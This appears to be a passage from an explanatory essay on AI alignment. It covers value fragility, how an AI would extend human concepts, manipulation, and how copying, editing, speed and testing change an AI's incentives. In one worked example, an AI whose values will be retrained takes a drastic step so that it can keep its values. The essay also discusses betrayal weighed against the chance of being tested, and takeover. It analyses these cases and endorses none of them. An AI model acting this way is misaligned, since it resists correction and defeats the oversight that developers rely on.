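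### Whether people would pass the same test

The argument about extreme options applies to any two agents whose values differ slightly, including two people, and Carlsmith asks what it implies about people. Some of his friends would be content with a future of perfect bliss repeated for ever, or with pleasant lives inside a simulation. Yudkowsky considers both futures worthless. If the friends still held these views after thinking them through, they would be little better than paperclip maximisers from Yudkowsky's point of view.

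The blogger Scott Alexander compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. The lines share a route between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so you can take any train, but after that one line goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs. Similarly, utilitarians and religious believers agree that you should give to charity and not steal from the poor. But if either group could remake the universe, the utilitarians might fill it with rats on heroin and the believers with people singing hymns.

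Much smaller differences in values could also matter. Two people who both want to fill the universe with pleasure might disagree about exactly which pleasure is best, and each would then see the other's universe as a waste. You might not even be able to trust your future self, since reading a book or falling in love could change what you want. Anyone who followed the argument to its conclusion would have to believe that only they, as they are now, were fit to run the world. Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky believes this, but anyone who accepts the argument needs a reason why it doesn't lead there.

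If the argument that small differences in values are disastrous implies that nearly all your friends would ruin the future, you might reasonably doubt the argument instead of your friends. If Carlsmith is right that many people would do far better than a paperclip maximiser, some small differences in values are harmless, and we would need to find out whether an AI's are. In the appendix to *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, he says it isn't clear that the characters of current AI systems are all that far from the human range, and that they might even be closer to some ideals of human virtue than many humans are.

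Another possibility is that people would come to agree if they knew more and thought for longer. Carlsmith calls this a convenient assumption that nobody has defended. It also fits badly with Yudkowsky's explanation of why an AI's values would go astray, because that explanation applies to people too. He says that reality corrects wrong beliefs but not wrong values. A bridge falls down if its builder is wrong about physics, but no similar failure corrects someone who wants the wrong things. So an AI that thinks hard about what it wants could end up wanting almost anything. Soares adds that the first AI minds will be a mess of connected parts, and that their behaviour will depend on how they settle their internal conflicts, which is also true of people.

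People start much closer together than people and AIs do, but that doesn't establish how close is close enough. Smaller differences are safer only if the damage shrinks along with them. In the last row of the table, the AI prefers one thing by just 1%, and the result would be the same if it preferred it by 50%.

Or we could accept the argument and conclude that no person should have unlimited power either. In practice, most societies limit their rulers with courts, elections and rival centres of power, so no ruler's values have to be exactly right. Similarly, the rule in the first row of the table that every share must stay between 8 and 12 protects the tenth thing from an AI that doesn't care about it at all.

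This seems to be the best of the answers, because it works whether or not value is fragile. But it only works if the limits hold, and a powerful enough AI might break them. Replacing one AI with many doesn't guarantee that the limits will hold. If each AI had a one-in-a-million chance of having acceptable values, the chance that any of a thousand independent AIs had them would be only about 0.1%. People who care about a good future would still need a share of the power.

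Fragility also makes the limits harder to maintain. If a small difference in values can make an AI's ideal future worthless to us, it can also make ours worthless to the AI. Peace on our terms would then offer the AI very little, so it would accept worse odds of success in trying to take over. It would have less reason to take that risk if peace were worth more to it.

### Extending a concept to cases nobody has met

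Even an AI that isn't maximising anything has to decide what our words mean in new situations. Carlsmith thinks human-like thinking matters for its own sake here. He means having concepts like ours and, above all, extending them to new cases as we do.

Philosophers go back and forth between their principles and their judgments about cases, revising each until they fit together as well as possible, a state they call reflective equilibrium. For example, philosophers once commonly defined knowledge as a belief that is true and justified. But suppose you look at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. Your belief about the time is true, and you have good reason to trust the clock, yet most people would say you don't know the time. You can change the definition, or decide that your intuition about the clock is wrong.

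An AI will face many questions of this kind, including moral ones such as whether we may use pigs in medical experiments. Carlsmith thinks that question may have no answer that every rational mind would reach. We might still want the AI to extend our moral ideas to such cases as we would, because that is our way of doing it. If so, teaching an AI ethics would be more like raising it in a culture than teaching it mathematics. People also differ in how they extend their moral ideas, so developers would still have to decide whose way to teach.

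The AI would need both the ability and the disposition to reason this way. Carlsmith expects the ability to come with greater intelligence, since a superintelligence could presumably predict how we would extend a concept. He worries more about whether it would extend the concept our way or, like the genie that knows what we mean and doesn't care, its own way.

He doesn't think the match has to be perfect. An AI that cares about schmonesty, and extends it in a slightly inhuman way, might still be honest whenever it matters. People often make philosophical mistakes without disaster. Unclear cases also tend to matter less. If you value life and can't decide whether a self-copying pattern in a computer program is alive, the pattern probably lacks much of what made you value life. You don't need subtle philosophy to see that an AI shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives.

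Small mistakes could still add up if each new judgment builds on the last, as court decisions build on precedent. If each judgment had a 99% chance of being one we would endorse, and the AI made 50 in a row, the chance that we would endorse them all would be only about 61%. People could correct mistakes as they occurred, but only in cases they understood.

Manipulation is the case that worries Carlsmith most. A superintelligence might know which true statements, in which order, would persuade you of almost anything. A good teacher also chooses what to tell you and when, but we don't call that manipulation. We would have to rely on the AI to find the line between the two, because we couldn't follow everything it was doing. Telling the AI to ask us wouldn't be enough, because we would be worried about its influence on our answer. Yudkowsky noticed a similar problem in the case of an AI told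 to ask us whether some odd object is a paperclip. If the AI is determined to get a yes, it can look for odd cases of "ask" and "us" instead.

Carlsmith would like to postpone most of these questions. Developers would first build AIs that avoid obviously dangerous behaviour, and use them for work that doesn't need such fine judgment. Those AIs could then help with the harder questions, perhaps by helping to build more human-like AIs or digital copies of human brains. But the question of manipulation can't be postponed, because these AIs would probably already be able to manipulate us. Carlsmith accepts that this is a serious exception to his view that somewhat alien motives can be safe. It is also one of the better arguments for making AIs human-like in a particular respect, since they would need to share our concept of manipulation, and a rough version of it might not be enough.

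### A human mind in an AI's position

Even if developers gave an AI the goals, concepts and drives of a decent person, such as a hospital pharmacist who cares about her patients, its situation would still differ from a person's. Its developers could copy it, edit it, run it faster than a human brain, and test it without its knowledge. Each of these would change what it made sense for the AI to do, even though it wanted the same things.

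Suppose there are a million copies of her, and each has a 0.1% chance of doing something terrible. If their failures are independent, about 1,000 copies will go wrong and the other 999,000 can help to stop them. Carlsmith hopes for something like this in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, where he expects most copies of an AI to stay reliable even if a few go rogue on very strange inputs. But identical minds often make identical mistakes. If the copies can only fail together, there is a 99.9% chance that none go wrong and a 0.1% chance that all million do. The average number of failures is the same, but if the copies did fail, there would be no reliable ones left to help stop them.

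Copying also changes what she has to lose. A human pharmacist who broke the law for her patients would risk her career and her freedom. A copy who cared only about the patients would lose little by being deleted, because the other copies would carry on her work. Punishment would deter her only if it threatened all the copies. She might be easier to deter if she were more selfish, because each copy would then want a long life for itself. That would make the copies rivals as well as partners, whereas caring only about the patients gives them every reason to work together.

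Developers can edit her values, which gives her a reason to hurry. Suppose she believes a new policy will harm patients. As a human employee, she could spend a year gathering evidence and have a 60% chance of getting the policy changed. As an AI, she might expect only a 10% chance of still caring about it after her next round of training. Waiting would then give her a 6% chance of success, so a drastic step with a 20% chance would look better. Her values are no worse than the employee's, but she can't count on keeping them. She would wait only if she also had a firm limit against drastic steps, or didn't mind being corrected. Editing also lets developers fix a fault in every copy at once, which nobody can do with people, but it would let a thief or a dishonest employee corrupt every copy the same way.

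Speed makes her harder to supervise. If she ran 50 times as fast as a human brain, she would live through about 125 days between six o'clock on Friday evening and six on Monday morning. People's values can change a good deal in four months, especially if they spend that time alone or with copies of themselves, so her supervisors would know her a little less well after each weekend. The checks that people place on each other also depend on everybody living at about the same speed. A court case that took a month would last about four years for her.

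Testing works in the developers' favour. Suppose that a fraction f of her apparent chances to misbehave are really tests, that she would gain G from a real one, and that she would lose C if she failed a test. If she can't tell which is which, and cares only about these consequences, she takes the chance only when

(1 − f)G > fC.

If 99 out of 100 chances to betray humans are tests, and an AI can't tell which are real, betrayal is worthwhile only if the gain from succeeding is more than 99 times the loss from being caught. Developers can also erase the AI's memory and repeat a test with small changes, whereas a person remembers being tricked. But an AI that knows most emergencies are staged might not take a real one seriously.

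Even extensive testing may not be enough for an AI that is copied many times. If an AI passes 3,000 realistic tests without a failure, which would be an astonishing record for a human employee, we can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below one in a thousand. But if a million copies then each face one real temptation, that rate still allows up to about a thousand failures.

These differences in circumstances may matter more than how an AI thinks. A paperclip maximiser with one human body, a human lifespan and ordinary abilities would be strange and possibly dangerous to the people around it, but it wouldn't threaten the world. The pharmacist with a million fast copies might, even though her learning, concepts, drives and behaviour are fully human. Circumstances seem to determine how much harm a mind can do, and they can give even a decent mind new reasons to do harm. They are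 also easier to control than drives, because developers know how to limit the number of copies and their speed, though developers have strong commercial reasons not to.

But circumstances don't determine what a mind will do with its opportunities. A million copies of the pharmacist would still be much less dangerous than a million copies of a sadist, and an AI that refused to seize power would be safer than either. How an AI thinks also affects how it understands its own situation. People developed their ideas of promises, punishment and death for beings with one body and one life. If the pharmacist makes a promise and her developers then copy her ten times, do all ten have to keep it? If they delete nine of the copies, have they killed nine people or only stopped nine programs? Human practice doesn't answer these questions. An AI with entirely human values would have to work out what those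 values meant for something like itself, and we would have to decide whether we agreed.
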